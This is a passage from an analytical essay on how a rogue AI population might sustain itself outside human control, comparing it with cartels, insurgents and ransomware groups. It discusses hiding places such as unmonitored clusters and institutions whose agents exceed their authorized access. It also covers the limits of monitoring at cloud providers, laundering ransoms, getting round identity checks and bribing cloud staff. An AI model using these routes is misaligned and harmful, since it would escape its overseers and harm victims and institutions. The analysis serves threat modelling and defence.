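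A rogue AI population could not hold territory as the Sinaloa cartel does, because it would have no gunmen to block the roads around its servers. Unless people defended the building, police could walk in and turn off the power. The AIs would therefore need either a host or a hiding place. The table compares four candidates.

| Possible haven | Capacity | Visibility to pursuers | Dependence on a host |
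|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant jurisdiction | Up to whole data centres | High for large sites | High, because the state can seize the machines |
| Privately held compute that nobody monitors | From one server to a modest cluster | Low if the model runs locally | High, because the owner pays for the power |
| Other people's compromised machines | Many machines, most of them weak | Low for one machine, higher for thousands | Low for any one owner |
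| Institution that does not know what it hosts | Whatever the institution provides | Low from outside | High, though the host does not know it |

A tolerant jurisdiction offers the most room to operate but is the hardest haven to hide. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, said that analysts can follow the construction of large data centres in satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. Visibility matters less if the state refuses to act, as the Taliban's years in Quetta show. Wijk's argument that some country would always have laxer chip rules relies on a haven of this kind.

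Private compute is easiest to hide when no records point to it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, worries about smuggled chips, which leave no formal sales records, and about chips in secret military sites, which governments may refuse to let others count. A rogue population could use such chips only if the owner knowingly let it in, or if it deceived the owner or broke in. An owner who rents out hidden machines for profit and asks no questions is a willing host, but can end the arrangement whenever someone offers more money or makes a serious enough threat.

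Criminals have long used other people's computers for tasks such as sending spam. Conficker, a worm that first appeared in 2008, infected millions of them. But running a capable AI model takes far more computing power than sending spam. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 have "extremely limited" reasoning. Home internet connections are also too slow for thousands of weak machines to work well as one strong one. Owners may replace or clean their computers at any time, so a rogue AI population would have to keep moving, as Guevara wanted his fighters to do. Hijacked data-centre servers would be far more powerful, but their operators have more reason to notice.

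A legitimate institution may be the best haven. Bollinger and colleagues describe "institutional compromise", in which an organization gives an AI agent real access to its systems and the agent gradually acts beyond what anyone intended. The agent doesn't need to steal chips or money because the organization supplies them, and a search for intruders won't find it because its access is authorized. They consider this more feasible in the near term than an agent that escapes and gathers resources by itself. Such an agent is not fully rogue as long as the staff can switch it off. But they won't do so if they see no reason to, and the organization may come to depend on the agent so heavily that switching it off would be expensive. Even an AI company can be slow to notice what its agents are doing, as OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents shows.

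Guerrillas have no exact equivalent of an unwitting host. They may hide among civilians, but somebody usually knows who they are, and RAND's categories all assume that the host knows it is sheltering them. An unwitting host is attractive to an AI agent because it has made no agreement that others could persuade it to abandon. But it also has no reason to protect the agent, so the haven may be lost within hours once someone explains what is running on the servers.

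### Unmonitored clusters and concentrated inference

How much room these havens would offer depends on where capable models can run. Barnett and Bollinger's team seem to disagree about this.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the weights of a dangerous model became public or leaked, he thinks it "very likely" that the model could run on a cluster nobody monitors. His definition of a dangerous model includes models that someone could modify to help build more harmful ones, and such a model might be unable to sustain a rogue population.

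Bollinger and colleagues argue that frontier inference happens at a small number of cloud providers, and that these providers are a chokepoint because any agent relying on a frontier model must send its reasoning through them. One of their interviewees, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to the providers the most reliable way to detect such agents today. He estimated that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen chips, and 72 or more in some designs.

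His numbers fit Barnett's fairly well. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, holds 640 gigabytes, so two servers could hold the model with room to spare. Greenblatt and Wijk had assumed much larger models, but even Wijk's twenty servers would fit in one room. Many companies and universities own that much hardware, so the chip requirement alone cannot explain the chokepoint. The chokepoint exists because a few companies keep the best weights secret and serve them from a few clouds.

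The two arguments therefore apply to different kinds of rogue AI. The chokepoint constrains hosted agents but not agents that run on copied or openly released weights, which are the ones Barnett is worried about. Which argument matters more will depend on how well companies guard their weights and how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Barnett agrees that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rogue population needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total they make up. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like the H100 and 99 percent of them were in monitored data centres. The remaining 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen. The owners of nearly all those chips would be using them for something else, so a rogue population could get far fewer.

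It isn't clear whether compromised consumer computers are becoming a better or worse haven. The engineer who dismissed consumer hardware told Bollinger and colleagues that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which pushes people towards the cloud. But Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. If abilities that now need a server rack will fit on a desktop machine in a few years, compromised computers would become a much better haven, though defenders would also have stronger models by then.

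The chokepoint doesn't make detection easy either. Bollinger and colleagues concede that traffic volume alone is of little help, because so many legitimate developers now send requests to the providers. A security engineer told them that after years of trying to flag unusual behaviour on servers automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". The providers can see which account is making each request, but outside observers cannot. If a model runs entirely on local hardware, outsiders can see almost nothing until its agents act on the internet.

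Agents on a hidden cluster would have much the same problem as the Algerian insurgents behind the French fences. To earn money, recruit helpers or attack anyone, they would have to communicate with the outside world, and pursuers could watch the services they used. A cluster that never connected to anything might stay safe for years, but its agents would accomplish very little.

### Whether a state would shelter an AI it does not control

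No state is known to have faced the choice of whether to shelter a rogue AI population, so the best available guide is what states have wanted from other groups they sheltered. Russia's arrangement with ransomware operators works because they have skills and access that the government finds useful, it can deny responsibility for what they do, and they live within its reach. An AI population could also offer useful work and deniability. A government under heavy sanctions or at war might care more about those benefits than about the risk of sheltering it.

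But a state that wants a hacker's skills has to deal with the hacker, whereas a state with a model running on servers in its territory can seize the weights. It could then run its own copies under supervision and switch off the rest. That would be safer than negotiating with the original agents, and it would give the state a model that it might not have been able to build. For most governments with competent engineers, I would expect capture to look better than shelter. — 

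Small or poor states may have no such engineers, and they also have fewer chips to offer.

A state would also have to trust the AI agents it sheltered. Ransomware operators obey the rule against attacking Russian targets partly because they and their families live in Russia, where the police can find them. Agents with copies in other countries would have less to lose if one host state turned on them, and the host could not be sure how many copies there were. If all the copies ran on the host's own machines, the host could cut their power at any time. The population would then no longer be fully outside human control, and might become a tool of the state.

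A government could more plausibly shelter a rogue AI by mistake. It might accept a stolen model, wrongly believing that its engineers had the agents under control. States can misjudge this, as Pakistan did with armed groups it sheltered. A state could also become an involuntary haven because it had data centres but few people able to inspect them, or because officials had been bribed to ignore the agents. In RAND's figures, governments defeated insurgents with involuntary havens no more often than those with willing hosts, which is some reason to take involuntary havens seriously.

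Other governments would pressure the host, and would probably push harder than they have over ransomware if they thought the AI threatened them directly. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few states that refused to let others track their chips. But he warns that tracking could become infeasible if those states held enough untracked hardware.

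## Earning and laundering money

Even in a haven, a group has to buy food, weapons, servers or an official's silence, and the sellers have to accept its money. Income from crime is often hard to spend at first. A trafficker with $10 million in cash in Chicago cannot wire it to a supplier in Colombia, and if he buys a house with it, the seller, the bank or the tax office may ask where it came from. The money becomes usable once the group can spend it where and on what it needs without leading the police to its members.

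Investigators usually divide laundering into three stages. Placement gets criminal income into the financial system, for example by mixing it with a restaurant's takings. Layering moves the money through a series of accounts, companies or currencies to make it hard to trace back to the crime. Integration returns it to the criminal as seemingly legitimate income, such as rent or the profit from a sale. Real schemes often skip a stage or merge two. Placement tends to be the most dangerous stage for drug traffickers, because large amounts of cash are hard to explain, though some banks have made it easy. US prosecutors said in 2012 that traffickers had sometimes deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in a day into a single account at HSBC's Mexican branches, using boxes built to fit the tellers' windows. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle the case.

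### Cash, taxes and cryptocurrency

Drug money is bulky. A US banknote weighs about a gram, so a million dollars in twenties weighs 50 kilograms. Roberto Escobar, who kept the Medellín cartel's accounts, claimed that the cartel wrote off a tenth of its money every year because rats ate it, water spoiled it or somebody lost it. Moving the cash is still a problem for the cartels. In 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, warned in March about cash smuggling by Mexico-based groups, in May about oil smuggling linked to cartels, and in August about cartels' use of Chinese laundering networks (FinCEN 2026).

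Those networks match two sets of customers with opposite needs. The cartel has dollars in the United States and wants pesos in Mexico. Some wealthy people in China want dollars abroad, but their government lets each citizen convert only $50,000 a year. A broker sells them the cartel's dollars, takes their yuan inside China, and pays the cartel in pesos, often with the proceeds of Chinese goods exported to Mexico. The cartel's banknotes never have to cross the border. Fees are harder to establish than ransoms because nobody has to report them. Several investigators say these brokers charge a few percent or less, while older networks charged closer to ten.

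Insurgents who hold territory can tax it, though they lose that income if they lose the territory. In 2000 the FARC announced a levy on everyone in Colombia with assets above $1 million and threatened to kidnap those who refused. Taliban collectors took a share of harvests and charged lorries at checkpoints, where they gave drivers receipts to show at the next one. Insurgents spend most of this money in the same districts, on food, fuel and wages, so little of it needs laundering unless they want to buy weapons abroad.

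Ransomware attackers are paid in cryptocurrency, so they have no banknotes to get into the banking system. In FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), bitcoin accounts for 97 percent of reported payments. The attackers nearly always collect the ransom in wallets they control themselves, without a company as intermediary, and then launder it through cryptocurrency exchanges. The difficult part is converting it into ordinary money, such as when a ransomware developer in Russia wants roubles to buy a flat.

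### What ransomware victims pay

FinCEN's figures are the best official ones, but they include attempted payments and cover only what American financial institutions noticed and reported. Its older figures need more caution because it gives two totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion, without reconciling them. Two companies provide more recent numbers. Chainalysis traces payments on the blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports its results. Coveware negotiates with attackers for victims and publishes quarterly figures for its own clients, most fully in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). One of its specialists told ASCII.jp, in *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), that 19 percent of clients paid in the second quarter of 2026,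 a record low.

The table also includes Chainalysis's payment rate for 2024, taken from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, taken from Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025).

| Period | Total paid | Victims who paid | Median payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | not given | $175,000 | FinCEN |
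| 2024 | $734 million | not given | $155,257 | FinCEN |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% | $12,738 | Chainalysis, in The Record and Computing |
| 2025 | $820 million, may reach $900 million | 28% | $59,565 | Chainalysis, in The Record |
| July to September 2025 | not given | 23% | $140,000 | Coveware, in Paganini |
| April to June 2026 | not given | 19% | $150,000 | Coveware and ASCII.jp |
| July to September 2026 | not given | under 25% | $400,000 | Coveware, in Help Net Security |

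Chainalysis and Coveware both find that most victims now refuse to pay ransoms, but they disagree about when this changed. Chainalysis reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 64 to 28 percent in a single year, while the share among Coveware's clients was already down to 28 percent in early 2024. The two companies are probably counting different victims. Chainalysis's median payment for 2024 is less than a tenth of FinCEN's, which suggests that Chainalysis counted many small payments that no American bank reported.

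The attackers' income has held up better than the payment rate. Chainalysis counted 50 percent more claimed attacks in 2025 than in 2024 and a much larger median payment, while total payments stayed about the same. A few large payments can also distort a quarter's average. Coveware's average payment for the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million, mainly because a group called Silent Ransom had threatened to publish law firms' confidential files.

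Police action seems to have cut income for a while. FinCEN's total fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, after the operations against AlphV and LockBit, although the number of incidents fell by only 2 percent. The median payment fell by 11 percent, so most of the drop must have come from the largest payments. FinCEN's figures by group also show how much income depends on large payments. From 2022 to 2024 AlphV took about $395 million in 353 incidents, or $1.1 million an incident, while a cheaper service called Phobos took $13 million in 202, or about $66,000 an incident.

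The operation against LockBit also gave victims a reason not to pay. Investigators found that LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid, despite promising to delete it. Many advisers had assumed the group would keep its word to protect its reputation. Coveware thinks victims are now more aware of what can go wrong after a payment, especially when the attackers have stolen data without encrypting anything. Only 15 percent of its clients in such cases paid in the second quarter of 2026.

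### Garantex and the customers who moved on

Ransomware groups are small customers of a large laundering industry. Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms for 2025, equal to about 1 percent of the total. A laundering service can therefore survive the loss of its ransomware customers, and ransomware groups can choose among many services.

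Garantex was an exchange where people could swap roubles for cryptocurrency. It was founded in Estonia in 2019 but effectively operated from Moscow's business district. In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it for laundering money for ransomware groups and online drug markets, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. It kept going for almost three more years. According to the Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, it changed its cryptocurrency addresses every day to make it hard for American exchanges to recognize and block its transactions. When Russian police asked for the records of an account belonging to co-founder Aleksandr Mira Serda, Garantex allegedly withheld his identity documents while handing over details of other customers.

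On 6 March 2025 American agents seized its web addresses, German and Finnish police seized its servers, and US authorities froze more than $26 million. Prosecutors charged Mira Serda and the technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, with conspiracy to launder money. Police in India arrested Besciokov soon afterwards, and he died in custody that August before trial.

A replacement exchange called Grinex had already opened in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, about three months before the seizure, according to CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit*, which draws on research by the blockchain analysts TRM Labs. Garantex had also started moving funds into A7A5, a cryptocurrency pegged to the rouble. After the seizure, Telegram channels directed Garantex's customers to Grinex, which credited them with A7A5 equal to their frozen balances. The US Treasury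 described the same migration of customers and funds when it sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, according to the American law firm Willkie (2025).

Grinex, the customers' second exchange, lasted little more than a year. In April 2026 someone stole more than a billion roubles, about $13 million, from its users, and it suspended operations. Grinex blamed Western intelligence services, though an ordinary thief or an insider could also have done it. TRM Labs found that TokenSpot, a possible front for Garantex, had lost money to the same address at around the same time, so one attacker may have hit both. According to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*, Transparency International Russia found that Garantex's former managers had built a network of several services, which continued to move money after Grinex suspended operations.

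Much of Garantex's business had little to do with gangs. The Insider cites an estimate by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that at least $1.3 billion of the $96 billion Garantex processed, a little over 1 percent, was linked to crime. Russian companies that cannot use Western banks also need such services, partly to import goods for the arms industry. This demand would keep Garantex's replacements in business even if every ransomware group shut down.

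The operation froze $26 million, but US authorities had also obtained copies of Garantex's customer and accounting databases, so moving to Grinex did not erase a customer's history. This matters most to customers who registered under their own names. An AI agent that had used a false name would be less exposed, but investigators could still use its transactions to find what it had paid for.

### Earning and spending without people

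Members of a rogue AI population would not need money for families or retirement. Their main costs would be compute, power and human help with tasks that require a physical body or a legal signature. They would have less use for integration, the stage of laundering in which a cartel boss turns his money into ranches and hotels. If a compute seller accepts cryptocurrency, the agents could use a ransom as soon as they were able to pay the seller with it.

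How agents would earn the money is less clear. Bollinger and colleagues describe one scenario in which an escaped agent collects bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws in their software. This work is legal, but companies normally want to know whom they are paying and may need tax details. Extortion doesn't require the agent to provide this information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers in July 2026 identified a campaign, JadePuffer, believed to be the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI. After an attack, though, a group still has to collect the ransom and find a way to spend it. A person may also have started the JadePuffer campaign and expected to keep the proceeds.

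An AI extortionist would have at least two handicaps. Victims who no longer trust criminals to delete stolen data would have little reason to trust an unknown AI, especially if other copies of the AI might hold the same files. Getting the biggest payments may also require people. Silent Ransom usually deceives law firms' staff by telephone, which an AI with a convincing voice could do. But Coveware reports that in some recent attacks the group's members walked into the offices posing as IT technicians and copied files from the machines there.

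### Identity checks

In most large economies, exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money must identify their customers, a process known as "know your customer". They record a name, address and date of birth, often compare an identity document with a live photograph, check sanctions lists, and report suspicious transfers. Cloud companies have fewer such legal duties. For a small account, many ask only for an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, and rely on the bank that issued the card to have identified its holder. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Larger orders usually go through a salesperson and a contract, so a population that wanted twenty servers, as in Wijk's example, would probably face more questions than one that wanted a single chip.

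A human fugitive still has a legal identity, and in a country that tolerates him he can use it to open a bank account, own a flat and sue a partner who cheats him. An AI agent has no passport and cannot own property in any country, so every account it uses must be registered to a person or to a company that people own. The agent can steal an identity, invent one or find someone willing to lend theirs. Frontier models struggled with identity checks in tests in early 2025, and even a model that passed would have an account that depended on a false statement. If a stolen or invented identity fails a later check, the provider can freeze the balance, and the agent has no legal way to get it back. Someone who lends an identity can keep the money or go to the police.

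These weaknesses support Ngo's argument that authorities could fairly easily stop rogue agents from paying for compute. But Bollinger and colleagues write that customers can currently buy access to commercial AI models pseudonymously, so an agent might not need to copy its weights or rent its own chips. It could pay for one model's output while it earned money, and move to another provider if the first one closed its account. Unusual bills might expose such an agent, but a strict check at an exchange would have little effect on it as long as it earned and spent cryptocurrency without ever converting it to dollars.

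### The public ledger

Bitcoin's ledger is public and permanent. It lists addresses rather than names, but once investigators connect an address to a person or a crime, they can follow the money in both directions, even years later. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, but he could safely spend only a small part of it. In 2022 US agents seized about 94,000 of the coins, by then worth $3.6 billion, and arrested him and his wife. Recovery can also be quick. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline paid DarkSide a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million. The FBI recovered 63.7 of them the next month, although a fall in the price had reduced their value to $2.3 million.

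Other currencies have different drawbacks. Stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, have an issuer that can freeze them. Chainalysis noted in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) that Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. Tether also helped investigate Garantex. Monero hides the details of its transfers, but FinCEN's data include only 55 ransomware payments in Monero, worth $25.8 million, against 3,489 in bitcoin. Victims probably find bitcoin much easier to buy at short notice.

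Investigators pursuing a human criminal hope to trace his money to an exchange that has his name on record. A rogue AI population has no name to find, but it would spend most of its money on computing, and the sellers know where their machines are. Police could follow the payments to the machines running the copies. An agent that stole computing would leave no such payments, but it would have to avoid being noticed by the machines' owner.

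### A monthly budget

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. If *R* is a population's monthly income, *f* the share that launderers take, *s* the share of the remainder that authorities seize, and *c* the monthly cost of running one copy of the model, then

copies sustained = *R*(1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) / *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that income is $100,000 a month, launderers take 20 percent, authorities seize 10 percent of the rest, and a copy costs $15,000. Laundering leaves $80,000 and seizures reduce that to $72,000, which pays for 4.8 copies. The population would have to earn $20,833 a month to support one copy.

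The next table shows what happens when one input becomes twice as unfavourable and the others stay the same. It also shows how far each input would have to move, on its own, before the money paid for only one copy.

| Input | Starting value | Twice as unfavourable | Copies then sustained | Value that leaves one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, *R* | $100,000 | $50,000 | 2.4 | $20,833 |
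| Laundering fee, *f* | 20% | 40% | 3.6 | 83% |
| Share seized, *s* | 10% | 20% | 4.3 | 81% |
| Cost per copy, *c* | $15,000 | $30,000 | 2.4 | $72,000 |

Halving income or doubling the cost of a copy halves the population. Doubling the fee or the share seized matters less because both start small. The authorities' impact also depends on how far they can change each input, which the record on ransomware helps to estimate.

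Income has changed the most. FinCEN's total fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, and an equal fall in income would reduce the 4.8 copies to 3.2. That total covers the whole trade, and police can cut a single group's income by more, as when AlphV collapsed and its income stopped. But Chainalysis's figures for 2025 suggest that attackers can make up for lower payment rates by finding more victims. To earn $100,000 a month at Coveware's payment rate and median payment for the second quarter of 2026, a group would need only three or four victims a month. A new AI population might need many more, because Coveware's clients are companies that can afford to hire a negotiator.

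There is less evidence that enforcement has raised laundering fees. Garantex's customers already had a new exchange to move to, and competition from Chinese brokers seems to have lowered the fees for laundering drug money. Seizures have also taken only a small share of criminal funds. The $26 million frozen at Garantex is about 2 percent of the criminal money that journalists traced through it, although much of that money had passed through long before the freeze.

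The harm from seizures depends on how they are spread over time as well as on the average share taken. If the authorities took 10 percent of the population's money every month, it would run slightly fewer copies. If they instead had a 10 percent chance each month of taking everything, the average loss would be the same, but the chance of at least one month without money in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. A cartel that misses a payday can ask its gunmen to wait, but a cloud company may switch off the machines when a bill goes unpaid. A population with no savings and one wallet could therefore lose all its paid-for copies in such a month. Savings or separate wallets would reduce that risk, but pursuers could also find and seize the savings.

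The cost of running a copy depends first on the model. In his 2024 argument, Segerie used a price of one dollar an hour per chip. At that price, a model that needs sixteen chips costs about $11,500 a month. Wijk's twenty servers would cost about $115,000 a month, so the $72,000 would not support one copy on that much hardware, although such a copy could run many agents at once. A small open model on a home computer that draws 500 watts would use about $54 of electricity a month at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, and if the computer belonged to someone else, its owner would pay. Agents running on small models could therefore survive on very little income, though they probably wouldn't earn much.

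Authorities can make the larger models more expensive for agents to use by pressing cloud companies to check their customers. Agents that failed the checks would have to buy from sellers who charge extra for skipping them. Pressure on cloud companies also gives pursuers an advantage they lack against a cartel, because closing an agent's account stops the copies running on it. When police close a trafficker's bank account, he still has his men, who may work on credit.

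## Corruption and protection

A cloud company closes an account only if someone there decides to or has set up software to do it automatically. Outlawed groups have long tried to corrupt the people who make such decisions, with payments, favours or threats. A bank clerk who doesn't report a deposit, or a dock worker who moves a container before customs can open it, may be as useful to a cartel as a corrupt police officer.

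Inaction is usually the easiest thing to buy. An officer who lets a lorry through looks much like one who failed to notice it, so he runs little risk. Warnings are more dangerous, because the police will look for a leak if a gang clears out an hour before every raid. A group may also want information from police files, such as an informant's name or the evidence against a member. Active help, such as an escort or a forged permit, tends to cost the most because it leaves witnesses and records.

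Protection through corruption depends on individual officials, often inside the agencies hunting the group, and it ends if the official retires, changes jobs or goes to prison. A safe haven protects everyone in a place. Russia's constitution, The Record notes, bars the extradition of its citizens, which protects even a ransomware operator in Moscow who has never bribed anyone. If he robs a Russian bank, however, he will need protection from someone in the security services.

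### Mexico's security secretary

Genaro García Luna headed Mexico's Federal Investigative Agency from 2001 to 2005, then controlled the federal police as secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012. According to *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024), the Sinaloa cartel paid him millions of dollars. In return, he let its drug shipments pass and gave it information about investigations, which it used to avoid arrest or attack rival traffickers. His officers also guarded cartel members, let them wear police uniforms and badges, and unloaded cocaine from planes at Mexico City's airport and delivered it to the cartel. Prosecutors said his help allowed more than a million kilograms of cocaine into the United States.

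The cartel paid him in dollars, packed in suitcases, briefcases and duffel bags, and it paid more as it grew. His protection helped it grow, so the bribes partly paid for themselves. Meanwhile, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave him several awards, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Helping one cartel against its rivals may have made the awards easier to get, because he could point to real operations against traffickers.

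A jury convicted Genaro García Luna in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him in October 2024 to 460 months in prison. Former cartel members had testified about the payments, and such witnesses usually hope for shorter sentences. His lawyers argue that at least four witnesses lied and that prosecutors withheld evidence, according to the Latin Times' *Genaro García Luna's Attorneys Request Hearing to Defend Appeal in Corruption Case*. The Justice Department answers that these claims come too late and would not undermine the verdict anyway. Infobae's *Ya hay nueva fecha para audiencia para Genaro García Luna en Nueva York* (2026) reports that the appeals court scheduled a hearing for the second week of November 2026. The trial court also found that, while awaiting sentence, he had tried to bribe fellow inmates to testify falsely.

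Even this much protection did not stop the pursuit of Mexican traffickers, because other agencies could act without the federal police. In December 2009 Mexican marines, using American intelligence, killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva, a trafficker who had bribed many officials.

### Evil Corp's father-in-law

The Russian ransomware group Evil Corp owed much of its protection to its founder's father-in-law. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes a family business in Moscow that extorted $300 million from victims worldwide. The founder, Maksim Yakubets, worked with his father, brother and two cousins. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was a former senior officer in a secretive unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and helped the group build relationships with intelligence officials. The agency reports that, before 2019, Russia's intelligence services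 assigned the group cyberattacks and spying operations against NATO countries.

In December 2019 the United States sanctioned the group, charged Yakubets and another leading member, Igor Turashev, and offered rewards for information leading to their arrest. Benderskiy then provided security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities left them alone.

The paper mentions no bribe to Benderskiy. The officials protected hackers who would work for them, and a family tie gave both sides some reason to trust each other. Favours of this kind can be harder to prove than cash payments. The National Crime Agency relied on police intelligence, a government assessment and reports from security companies, and no court has tested its claims about Benderskiy.

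His protection kept people out of prison but did not stop the business from declining. After the sanctions, members became suspicious of one another, abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. Yakubets and Turashev had already fallen out, and the sanctions made the split worse. The rest of the group used several new strains of ransomware to disguise its work, and one brought in a $40 million ransom, the largest on record at the time. But the group lost influence, and Yakubets's deputy became an affiliate of LockBit. In October 2024 the UK, with the United States and Australia, announced sanctions on 16 people it described as members. The National Crime Agency named Benderskiy among those the UK sanctioned.

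### Silver or lead

Colombian traffickers gave officials a choice between *plata* and *plomo*, silver and lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, built a mathematical model of groups that can use both. A simpler version of the official's decision shows how they fit together. Let *b* be the bribe, *t* the harm the official expects if he refuses, and *c* the cost he expects if he accepts, including the risk of prison and any shame. He gives in if

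*b* + *t* ≥ *c*

The smallest bribe that works is therefore *c* − *t*. If he would want $50,000 to accept without a threat, but counts the danger of refusing as a $40,000 loss, the threat lowers the necessary bribe to $10,000.

Bribing an official as well as threatening him also lowers a cartel's risk of retaliation by the state. Making a threat carries little risk, but killing an official can provoke a severe response. After traffickers in Guadalajara murdered the DEA agent Enrique Camarena in 1985, the United States put so much pressure on Mexico that police arrested two of the organization's leaders within about two months. An official who gets money as well as a threat is more likely to agree, so the cartel has to kill fewer people. Once he has taken the money, he also can't report the threat without risking exposure of the bribe.

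Dal Bó and his co-authors predict more corruption where threats are easier to make and where officials control more resources. They also predict that violence will keep able people out of public office. Their argument suggests that raising officials' pay may lead criminal groups to rely more on threats, because well-paid officials have more to lose from taking a bribe. A paper in the February 2026 issue of the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* found this effect by examining a threshold above which officials earned more. According to the American Economic Association, higher pay reduced misconduct among officials who dealt with public contracts, but criminal groups attacked them more often.

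### Neighbours who say nothing

Most people who could inform on a cartel or guerrilla movement keep quiet without ever being bribed, because they like the group, depend on it or fear it. Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, paid for hundreds of houses for poor families in the city. He also offered a bounty for every police officer killed there. Residents therefore had reason to protect him out of both gratitude and fear.

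This silence protects a group from people it has never approached individually, and can last for years without further payment. But fear works only if people think the group will find out who talked. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, killed dozens of people it accused of informing, and relied on local sympathizers to tell it whom to suspect. A group with no supporters living nearby would find it hard to make people afraid to report it in an anonymous telephone call.

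### Buying help online

A rogue AI population might seek help from a cloud company's employee, though it would get little from a police escort. The employee could ignore complaints about an account, or warn the AIs when investigators ask for the account's records. A technician could install machines for them and keep them running. Some of this help would require physical work, but the AIs could arrange all of it in writing.

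Criminals already bribe employees they have never met. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' records. An AI agent with cryptocurrency could make the same kind of offer, and the employee could not easily tell that it came from software.

An AI could also hold far more conversations than a human recruiter. *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* (Yeo, 2026) describes how Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who had joined Islamic State in Syria, won followers at home through Facebook and Telegram by building their trust personally, which took a great deal of work. Yeo thinks AI agents could soon find susceptible people, approach them under invented identities and keep many relationships going at once. He found no evidence that any organized group was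 yet using chatbots this way. He also thinks making credible first contact is a major obstacle, and he wants platforms to link every account to a real person.

### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled humans could persuade 6,923 people, using four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

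The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the randomly chosen one. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Some came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows the shift in opinion, in points out of 100, compared with the control group.

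| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

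In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

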